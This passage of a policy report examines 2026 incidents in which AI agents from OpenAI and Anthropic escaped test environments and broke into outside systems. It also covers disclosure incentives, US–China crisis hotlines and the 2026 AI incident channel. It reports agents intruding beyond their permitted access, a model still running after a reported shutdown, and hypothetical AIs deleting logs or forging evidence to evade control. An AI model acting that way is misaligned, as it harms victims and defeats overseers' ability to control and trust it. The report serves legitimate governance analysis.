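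| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | The names of the three organisations |

Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case and three days to tell the victims. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took eight weeks to find the break-in and another four to report it. A notification deadline would have shortened only OpenAI's four-week reporting delay, because a company cannot report a break-in it has not found.

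### How governments reacted

Australia's government was angry with OpenAI but did not treat the break-in as a hostile act. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the portal to a yard with a fairly low fence that the agent had climbed. "It was unintended," Marles said, and nobody had asked the agent to do it. The government still opened an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why its own security agencies had missed the break-in. Prime Minister Albanese described the case in a speech to the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). OpenAI promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October.

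Albanese also guessed at a motive. The agent was working on a training exercise, but he assumed there were commercial reasons for an AI to look into spending on particular medicines. The guess did little harm between allies, but officials in a rival country who found the same agent in their health ministry's computers might have assumed it was spying for Washington.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that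 the EU's AI Act exempts research and so would not cover such tests.

No government appears to have treated any of the cases as an attack by another state. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how rivals would react. Australia is an American ally, the stolen data was not very sensitive, and the break-in had ended long before the Australian government learned of it. By then OpenAI had also explained what happened. Hugging Face had no such explanation when it found its intruder, and it called in law enforcement, as any company would after an ordinary crime.

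None of the cases has been publicly linked to a Chinese victim or developer, but some victims remain unnamed, so outsiders cannot fully check this. The one known Chinese connection is the AI model that Hugging Face ran on its own machines to deal with the break-in, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the episode was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to AI models was making software harder to secure.

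### When disclosure pays

A company that finds such a break-in before anyone else does can keep quiet. In a simple model, telling the victim pays if

C < p × F + H

where C is the cost of disclosing, p is the chance that the victim or the public will find out anyway, F is the penalty for having hidden the break-in, and H is the harm of coping with it alone.

Suppose disclosing an incident would do a company 10 units of harm, and the penalty for concealing it is 30. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected penalty is 15, so the company should disclose. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty is 6, and the company does better by staying silent unless handling the incident alone would do more than 4 units of harm. If handling it alone would do no harm, the company should disclose only when the chance of discovery is above one in three.

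The chance of discovery also grows with time. If it is 20% in each month, it reaches 36% over two months, which is enough to favour disclosure. An executive who thinks only about the next few weeks may therefore choose silence when someone looking further ahead would disclose.

OpenAI's behaviour roughly fits the model. It confirmed its part in the Hugging Face break-in within about a day, when the victim was already investigating and had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. It took much longer to tell Australia, whose agencies had noticed nothing, and apparently said nothing about the wiki, which volunteers could hardly have traced to a particular company. But we cannot infer a company's motives from a few cases, and OpenAI's explanation that it wanted a complete account may also be true. Anthropic fits less well, since it told its victims within three days of finding the cases in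 its own records. It may have thought discovery was more likely once everyone was looking for such incidents, or it may have cared about more than the expected penalty.

The model also leaves out how disclosure benefits everyone else. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for break-ins that it had missed since April. A company that weighs only its own costs and penalties will disclose less often than is best for the public.

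Companies' willingness to disclose incidents depends partly on what happened to those that disclosed earlier ones. OpenAI reported the Medicare case itself, then faced a criminal inquiry and a bill for Australia's cyber defences, and apologised publicly twice. Other companies could conclude that it is safer not to search their records, especially as searching is expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day. But Albanese objected mainly to the delay and the use of a generic email address, so the consequences might have been much milder if OpenAI had promptly notified the right office.

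### How rivalry changes the calculation

Disclosure is riskier between rivals because a notice can reveal what a country's best models can do and how badly their owners control them. The recipient can also use the admission as propaganda.

Rivals are also more likely to discover an intrusion, because their intelligence services watch each other's networks, but they may blame the wrong actor. They may also keep the discovery secret to avoid revealing how they made it. The company responsible would then think nobody had noticed, while officials on the other side were already treating the intrusion as an attack.

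The penalty for concealing an incident could be far larger between rival powers. Australia could threaten OpenAI with prosecution, but a rival that found a hidden intrusion in its power grid might retaliate against American networks. The harm of handling an incident without the victim's help matters less, because a rival would be less likely to help anyway. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out what had happened by comparing stolen credentials, and few governments would want to do that with an adversary.

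Some of these changes favour disclosure and others favour secrecy. Suppose rivalry raises the loss caused by disclosure from 10 to 25 and the penalty from 30 to 100, while no help can be expected. Disclosure is then the better choice if the chance of discovery is above 25%, slightly lower than the one-in-three threshold between friends. So rivalry does not always favour secrecy, at least if the same party bears all the losses.

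But a company would bear only part of them. If 80 of the 100 fell on its country, through retaliation or a broken negotiation, and 20 on the company itself, the company would do better not to disclose the incident even if it were certain to be found out, while its government would want it to disclose it. A government that wants to warn a rival in time has to make its companies report to it first, or make reporting less harmful to them. This also applies to the incident channel agreed in September 2026, because officials can pass on only what they know.

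### The dismissed safety researchers

Outsiders often depend on employees to learn what a company has done. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in alongside OpenAI's own review. Six weeks after their report, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

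*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of the firings. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of its rules on handling sensitive information, and insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak, one of the researchers, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

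Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule in a conversation that helps an outside evaluator. Deciding between them would require seeing the rules and the messages. Whoever is right, if other employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, a hidden incident is less likely to come out, and in the model above that makes silence more attractive. Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses this by permitting Anthropic employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

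### Telling one's own government first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a different kind of danger, after first telling their own government. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

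Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to those standards. The United States also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was real and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

There is good reason for the secrecy, because publishing a method for breaking codes would help every criminal who could use it before the repairs were finished. Telling Hugging Face about a break-in, by contrast, helps the victim repair the damage. Governments needed time to prepare, and the companies at least told everyone else which standards were safe.

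A rival government could still be suspicious. It would know that the United States had learned of weaknesses in widely used codes before the public did, and that the National Security Agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It could not check how long Washington had known or whether anyone had used the weaknesses in the meantime. The companies could reduce that suspicion by publishing the dates when they told the government, without revealing how to break the codes.

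## US–China hotlines and the AI incident channel agreed in 2026

When an AI incident crosses a border, one government has to reach the other quickly. The United States and China have had hotlines since 1998, but in several crises Chinese officials took hours or days to answer American calls, or never did. The AI incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 adds another line, and how well it works will depend partly on why the earlier ones failed.

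### The lines built since 1998

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes how the United States and China have usually negotiated crisis lines after a scare. A confrontation over Taiwan in 1996 led to talks about a secure telephone link between the two presidents, and the foreign ministers announced the link in April 1998. That January, the two sides had signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the American-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, it set no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. Two nonbinding memoranda in 2014 added some rules and provided for each military to notify the other of major activities.

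The line between the two defence ministries took longer. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s, and China agreed to it in February 2008. The two sides added video calls in 2015 and opened a separate line for cybercrime in 2016.

Setting up a call on the US–China defence line takes 48 hours' notice, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), a set of provisional proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In 1967, by contrast, a message from Moscow reached President Johnson over the teleprinter hotline in seventeen minutes.

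### What happened when Americans called

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said it was an accident. Chinese leader Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days, and China suspended military contacts. Of the known cases, this one most resembles an accident notice, because Clinton was trying to explain a mistake that had already happened.

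In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese foreign ministry took twelve hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, according to Freeman and McFarland. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential line also went unanswered after the collision. The two accounts describe different lines, so both may be right.

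Later cases followed a similar pattern. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio messages asking for its return and then ignored them. In 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, neither the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, could reach a Chinese counterpart. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed its airspace. China refused Austin's call on the defence line, which American officials had thought was meant for such events. China's defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

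The best-known success came in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese commanders feared that the United States might attack them before the American presidential election. Milley used the defence line to reassure his counterpart, reportedly telling him, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time" (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, through which the Pentagon had learned of the Chinese worry.

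In 2020 Beijing feared an attack and wanted to hear from Washington, while in 2023 it had to explain its own balloon. This suggests that Chinese officials would listen if an American model got into a Chinese power grid, but would say little if a Chinese model got into an American one. The embassy bombing is evidence against this rule, because China was the injured party and Jiang still would not talk. Six cases are also too few to settle the question, and they may be a biased sample. Most crisis communications are classified, as Ruhl points out, and a call that prevented trouble is less likely to reach the press than one that nobody answered.

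### Why Beijing often does not answer

American ships and aircraft operate close to China far more often than Chinese ones operate close to the United States. If both sides know that a phone call can contain the damage from a collision, the United States can operate there at less risk. Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders therefore see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders", which encourage the risky operations that China wants to stop. By not answering, Beijing keeps the risk high and gives Washington a reason to stay further away.

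Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick call could end a crisis before China has gained anything. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that American and Soviet forces were roughly balanced, whereas China is weaker than the United States and cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing cares more about building retaliatory forces and keeping them secret than about reassuring Washington. Chinese officials also regard the hotlines as a distraction from what they consider the root problem, Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and "core interests".

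The seatbelt argument applies only partly to AI. An American company is unlikely to test its models more recklessly because a diplomat could explain an accident to Beijing afterwards. China also develops frontier models and could one day need to explain an accident of its own, whereas it flies few surveillance missions off California that might need explaining. Chinese leaders could still refuse to talk to keep up the pressure on Washington, especially if an incident came during a dispute over Taiwan or trade.

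The Chinese government's decision-making is a bigger obstacle. Information moves up the hierarchy slowly, and a junior official who talked to Americans without permission could face accusations of foreign influence. Freeman and McFarland think nobody in the system wants to reply until the top leadership has settled on a position. That may take days, and an AI agent can get into many computers in that time.

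A text link would ease this problem. According to Freeman and McFarland, Ruhl has proposed one that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived without commenting on its contents. An accident notice also needs less from the recipient than a negotiation does. If Clinton had been able to send a written explanation in 1999, it would have reached Beijing whether or not Jiang wanted to talk, although Jiang might not have believed it.

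Receipts would matter more as the line became more reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government fails to answer 80% of calls in innocent crises and 90% when it is hiding an attack. The caller then learns almost nothing from silence, and a 1% chance of attack stays at about 1%. Now suppose staff answer 99% of messages in ordinary times but would fail to answer half of them during an attack. Silence then multiplies the odds of an attack by 50, raising the same 1% chance to about one in three. Because an innocent silence is more alarming on a reliable line, an official waiting for instructions needs a way to tell the caller that they are waiting.

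### How the two governments came to agree

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. China sent foreign ministry diplomats rather than technical experts, which limited what the two sides could discuss, according to *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. The meeting did not set up a channel for AI incidents.

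The idea came up again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would soon discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Elmgren and Koh think Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model whose hacking skills worried both governments, had made Washington take the risks more seriously. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent attributed the talks to the American lead in AI and said there would probably be none if China were ahead.

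Signals were mixed in the months before the next summit. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes a post by China's state television that many readers took as Beijing's conditions for talks. The first condition was that the two sides separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was that the United States show that any rules would bind its own companies, and investigate those companies before asking China to disclose risks. On 8 September, Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development because "the Chinese won't pause".

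On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted "more transparency between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Chinese state media reported only that the two had discussed AI-related issues. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out American controls on exports of advanced chips, and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Leaving chips out probably helped, much as the 1963 hotline became possible once Washington had separated it from general disarmament.

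Trump seemed less interested than Bessent. On 24 September, with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always stay "under human control". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports these remarks along with an announcement the same day by China's commerce ministry that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, evidently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

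### The September agreement in two versions

The White House published its account of the agreement late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government followed on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI".

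The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the new name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government did not use it in its own English statement, and neither did the state news agency in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026). The difference may only reflect the president's preference for the term. But many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so a Chinese lawyer reading the American text could ask whether it covers an ordinary chatbot's mistake. A one-sentence definition in the working documents would settle this.

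The two texts also differ in smaller ways. In the American version, the two countries "established" an AI dialogue that would next meet "by" November, while in the Chinese version they agreed to establish one that would meet "in" November. In both texts the governments agree to establish the channel, so neither claims that it already existed.

China's foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, ABC News reported. The public texts do not cover how the memorandum relates to the AI channel. An error like the false report about the Chinese ship in spring 2026 could fall under both, since AI helped cause it and the armed forces acted on it.

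### Shenzhen and after

Bessent gave the fullest public description so far in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that each government would notify the other of incidents involving its own models.

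Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though Trump gave no details. A day later Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, does not mention the incident channel.

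By early December neither government had publicly said that the channel was open or named the people who would run it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Ten weeks is not a long delay for a hotline. The superpowers took about two months to open theirs after signing a detailed agreement, and the American-Chinese defence line took years to negotiate. But small unsettled questions delayed the joint warning centre in Moscow until a larger dispute stopped it, so there is reason to worry if the details of the AI channel remain open for much longer.

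### What the governments have not settled

Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said publicly which incidents would call for a notice, and the Shenzhen summit did not change that. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to events that endanger life or property and need "an urgent large-scale response". Under that definition, OpenAI would have had no reason to report its break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. A threshold based on damage therefore excludes some incidents that a rival could easily misread.

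Bessent's phrase about each side's own models leaves unclear who is responsible when a model is developed in one country and used in another. The leading Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download. If a criminal group in a third country ran one of these on rented American servers and used it to attack a hospital, Beijing might reasonably deny that the incident was China's. The governments could assign responsibility to the model's developer, its operator or the country where the servers are located. The operator usually has the logs and the power to stop the system, so the operator's government is often the best one to send the notice, though the developer's government may know more about what the model can do.

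Staffing is also undecided. Treasury Secretary Bessent and He Lifeng, who handles economic policy, led the talks. R Street argues that the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI safety. That objection is weaker against negotiating a telephone line than against writing test standards, but the people who operate the line will need to understand what an engineer is telling them and have the authority to send a first message in the middle of the night.

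The governments have not announced deadlines for sending or answering a notice, or said what the recipient should do next. Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considers this the main weakness. According to EconoTimes' summary of the article, LaRoche cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

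LaRoche is right that a line alone cannot supply those criteria. The Cold War example only partly supports the point, because the superpowers opened their hotline eight years before they agreed on when to report a nuclear accident, and Johnson's 1967 message about the USS *Liberty* served its purpose without agreed criteria. A channel would be worth opening now, even if the definitions took another year. But Johnson only had to say where some aircraft were going, and an official describing a software failure will need a shared vocabulary much sooner.

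### The 1971 agreement as a yardstick

The American-Soviet agreement of 1971 on nuclear accidents had answers to most of these questions:

| Question | 1971 agreement | AI incident channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What calls for a notice? | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war | A "serious" incident, with no published definition |
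| Who sends it? | The government involved in the incident; for unidentified objects or interference, the government whose warning system detects them | The government whose models are involved, as Bessent describes it |
| How soon? | Immediately | Promptly, as Bessent describes it; no published deadline |
| By what route? | The hotline, if urgent | A direct channel, with no published host or equipment |
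| What must the owner do? | Try at once to make the weapon harmless or destroy it | Nothing published |
| Is there advance notice of risky activities? | Yes, for some missile launches | Nothing published |
| What happens afterwards? | The two sides consult on problems | Possibly a discussion in the AI dialogue |
| Are there inspections or penalties? | No | None announced |

So far the AI channel is more like the 1963 hotline, which the leaders did not have to use. Even the hotline agreement, though, specified the route and the machines. The United States and China may have agreed on more than they have published. Washington and Moscow apparently kept a 1976 protocol on emergency messages secret until 2013.

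Article 3 may be the most useful part of the 1971 text to copy. Under it, a government that detects something alarming contacts the other side. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face knew it had an intruder a week before OpenAI realised that the intruder was its own. A channel limited to notices from the owners of AI models would have carried no messages about the intrusion that week. The channel should also carry questions from victims, with enough technical detail for the other government to ask its companies to search their records.

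The 1971 trigger is a poorer model because it left each government to judge its own case, and the word "serious" leaves even more to judgment. A stricter rule could require notice whenever a company finds that its model has entered a computer system in the other country without permission. Engineers can establish that from logs without judging how alarming it is. The rule would produce many minor notices, but handling them would keep the staff in practice. Governments would probably want an exception for their own spying, and intrusions that companies hadn't found would go unreported.

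Neither arrangement protects against lies. A government could attack a power grid through an AI system and then use the channel to call it an accident. It could also send a false query to learn which intrusions the other side had noticed. As a warning about secret cheating, R Street cites the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

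That case is less worrying for a notification line, because countries that trusted the Soviet signature gave up weapons of their own, whereas a country that receives a false accident notice keeps all its forces and can continue to investigate. It would mainly lose time, if its officials relaxed when the message arrived. They can avoid this by expelling the intruder and protecting their networks as they would in an attack, and using the notice only to decide whether to hold back from retaliation. As the shutdown records showed, they should give a notice little weight until the sender supplies evidence that an attacker would have strong reason to withhold. A country that sends a query could reveal what it has detected, so it might describe only one affected machine.

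### Ruhl's two proposals

Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, suggested an AI hotline two years before the governments agreed on one. The suggestion was for either a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. Ruhl imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US Navy needing to tell China that the drone's movements are unintended. In another scenario, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is gathering money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. China might have only minutes to get American help.

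The existing defence line would suit the drone case if it were faster, but 48 hours' notice is useless once a drone is off course. The stock market case is harder because neither government owns the system. A channel limited to each side's own models would not formally cover it, though officials could still use the line.

Ruhl's other proposal is an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", named after the 1971 pact. Besides covering accidents, it could include advance notice of large training runs and of new military systems that use AI, as the 1971 agreement did for some missile launches. The analogy is weak for training runs. A missile launch is visible to the rival and can look like an attack, so notice prevents a misreading. A training run happens inside a data centre, where a rival is unlikely to mistake it for anything hostile, so notice would reveal a good deal but prevent few misreadings.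 Advance notice makes more sense for drone exercises, which the other side's radars will pick up.

Others have suggested rules for such drones modeled on the 1972 naval agreement. The US National Security Commission on AI proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has also pointed to the 1972 pact as a model. Support from both countries is encouraging, although neither the commission nor Zhou can commit their government to an agreement.

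### Civilian hosts and routine use

The most detailed public design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Elmgren and Koh want a channel between the United States and China alone, with formal recognition from both governments and no enforceable duties. Notices would be voluntary and limited to technical facts. The channel would handle malfunctions, loss of control, thefts by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and unintended effects across borders. The two governments would discuss attacks by states in other forums.

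The exclusion of hostile acts will be hard to apply, because attribution may take weeks. Elmgren and Koh limit it to clearly hostile acts that investigators have attributed to a state, so in practice nearly every event would start on the channel. The governments would need to agree on how to move an event elsewhere without cutting off contact about it.

A three-tier framework would govern when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. It builds on the distinction the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. Tiers would let a junior official send a routine message without implying an emergency. The two sides could then learn each other's habits from these routine messages, as American and Russian officers have done from the thousands of notices their risk reduction centres have exchanged.

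Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end of the line with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier developers. The State Department already runs the American risk reduction centre and has the staff and equipment needed. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and is close to the top leadership. Each side needs both a diplomatic office and one that works on AI, because diplomats may not understand the incident and engineers may not be allowed to talk to foreigners.

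The two researchers prefer civilian offices because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. China did cancel several military dialogues after Pelosi's visit in 2022. But a civilian host offers limited protection, since China's civilian foreign ministry kept the American ambassador waiting for twelve hours in 2001. Routine use may protect the line better, because either side would give up more by suspending a service that both use every week than by leaving a crisis telephone unanswered.

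*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes regular meetings to support the channel. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information, write the notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. The reviews would resemble the annual meetings at which the American and Soviet navies went through complaints, and would give each side a chance to correct an early mistake. The proposal is modelled on the 1998 maritime agreement, which shows both the promise and the weakness of the idea. Meetings under that agreement have lasted for decades, but China cancelled them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and they resumed only in 2024.

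### Concessions and binding limits

China could demand something in return for taking part, as Elmgren and Koh say it has done with earlier arrangements. The obvious demand would be looser controls on chips, which Roytburg says was one of Xi's main requests at the September summit. Beijing could also join first and seek concessions later by threatening to suspend the channel whenever Washington did something it disliked.

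The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. China agreed to the channel in September even though the American proposal left out chips. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules further, and China did not publicly withdraw from the channel. This is a weak test, because China had not yet begun operating the channel and so had nothing to suspend.

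Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both sides to feel roughly the same danger, since neither can then demand concessions for something it wants itself. Xi has called for systems to warn of technological risks and has mentioned technological loss of control as a concern. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders are probably more afraid of a model from an American company than of one from their own. If so, Beijing has good reason to value the channel even without concessions, because the companies behind the publicly known break-ins of 2026 were all American. American critics might complain that Washington was admitting to most of the incidents, but the warnings would still serve American interests if they stopped China from retaliating for an accident.

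R Street raises the opposite worry, that the United States could give away too much by talking. Its commentary cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other signatories had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. R Street fears that a friendly AI dialogue could similarly lead to limits that only the United States would respect. Compliance would be hard to check, because nobody can measure AI capability the way inspectors once measured warship tonnage.

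R Street praises the Cold War hotline and does not object to crisis lines, but its fear of drift has some basis in the current debate. The Center for American Progress lists an "AI red phone" first, followed by a working group on slowing AI development, and Ruhl's notices of training runs could be a first step towards capping them. In the Cold War, the talks on limiting weapons came first and produced the 1971 accident agreement, which restricted no weapons itself. An AI channel with a narrow written purpose could also stay separate from any limits on AI. If the two governments later wanted such limits, they would still have to negotiate them and defend them at home.

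### What governments know about their own companies

A government can give notice only of what it knows, and in 2026 the companies themselves often learned of incidents late. OpenAI took eight weeks to find its break-in at the Medicare portal. Elmgren and Koh call incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries and warn that poor information within each country could cause confusion between the two.

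The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the major American companies to evaluate their models before release. But the break-ins happened during the companies' own training and tests, and such an evaluation would not necessarily reveal them. State attorneys general opened investigations of OpenAI after the Hugging Face case. In September the Center for American Progress could not tell whether the federal government was investigating. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models, but not until January 2028.

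China's regulator also assesses models before release, and Beijing has more power to order a company to report, but neither guarantees better information. The managers at Chernobyl worked for the state and still sent a false report on the first day. A Chinese company that feared punishment might delay reporting as long as OpenAI did, or longer.

Elmgren and Koh favor opening the channel without waiting for better domestic reporting, and the 2026 cases support their view. Anthropic found its three break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. A query from Beijing could likewise prompt a search by an American company that did not know its model had left the test environment. For the first day, Washington could honestly say only that it did not know and was checking. The channel should have a standard message for this, so that officials do not have to choose between silence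 and a denial that might prove false.

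## How an uncontrolled AI system differs from a missile alarm

The companies involved in the 2026 break-ins eventually found and stopped their agents, but in a loss-of-control incident the operators cannot promptly do so. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for managing such incidents, including those in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and notes that very little research covers what to do after a system escapes. If a system escaped during a confrontation between the United States and China, each government would have to work out what had happened while expecting the worst of the other.

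In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), four groups of Americans played the president's senior national security advisers in a crisis of this kind. In the first turn, an unknown attacker has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the scenario, investigators blame uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

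The players' plans depended on whom they suspected. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to pre-empt China around Taiwan. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. The script fixed the week's delay, so the exercises do not show how long attribution would really take. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts, and nobody played the Chinese government. But the two plans would conflict whoever was playing, because a country mobilising against China can hardly ask for its help at the same time.

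### Weeks instead of minutes

A missile alarm resolves itself within about half an hour, because by then warheads have either landed or not. An escaped AI system can copy itself to other computers, and its absence never becomes obvious. Suppose engineers clean 200 infected machines, with an independent 98% chance of success on each. The chance that all 200 are clean is 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2%. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in July 2026, when it found another model running six days after staff had reported that the whole family was shut down.

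The extra time also helps, because leaders with weeks to decide can question engineers, correct a mistaken notice and change their minds. But it also gives them more chances to make a mistake. If each day carries a 1% chance of a serious misjudgment on either side, the chance over thirty days is about 26%. Kempkey and colleagues, who study wars other than those between great powers, think fighting could make an uncontrolled system harder to observe, attribute and stop, though they consider this the most speculative part of their analysis.

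### A system that can alter the evidence

The faulty chip of June 1980 had no aims, and officers noticed that its numbers made no sense. A misaligned AI system might have a reason to keep two governments from cooperating, because they would have the best chance of stopping it together. It could delete logs, plant traces that pointed to a Chinese hacking group, or send a false message in an official's name. Gruetzemacher cites research in which AI systems schemed, deceived people and resisted shutdown. In none of the publicly known break-ins of 2026 did a model try to set two governments against each other, and Anthropic found no sign that models tried to conceal anything in its four cases.

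People forge evidence too. The designers of the 1963 hotline expected distrust, so each side made the key tapes for its own messages, and the embassies delivered them. Governments could similarly protect an AI channel by keeping its equipment off any network that an escaped system might reach. Protecting the evidence is harder, because shutdown records are worth much less if the system had access to the computer that kept them. Investigators would need evidence the system could not edit, such as an inspector's report that a data centre had no power.

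### Owners, networks and admissions

Governments own their nuclear missiles, but a company may own the AI system. In Ruhl's stock market scenario, the owner is a laboratory in a third country, and neither Washington nor Beijing can give it orders. This difference matters less than it seems, because the treaty that followed Chernobyl requires governments to report accidents at civilian plants, and a government can order a company on its territory to cut the power. Also, once copies of the system are running elsewhere, the owner may be no better able to stop them than anyone else.

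Stopping the system may also require access to a rival's networks. In June 1980 American bomber crews ended their part of the alert by shutting down their own engines. If an AI system has copies in both countries, neither government can remove every copy by itself, and each would hesitate to let the other's experts search its computers because they could use the search to spy. Smith and colleagues report that the players partly addressed this problem by looking for measures worth taking whoever was responsible. These included steps each government can take on its own territory, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

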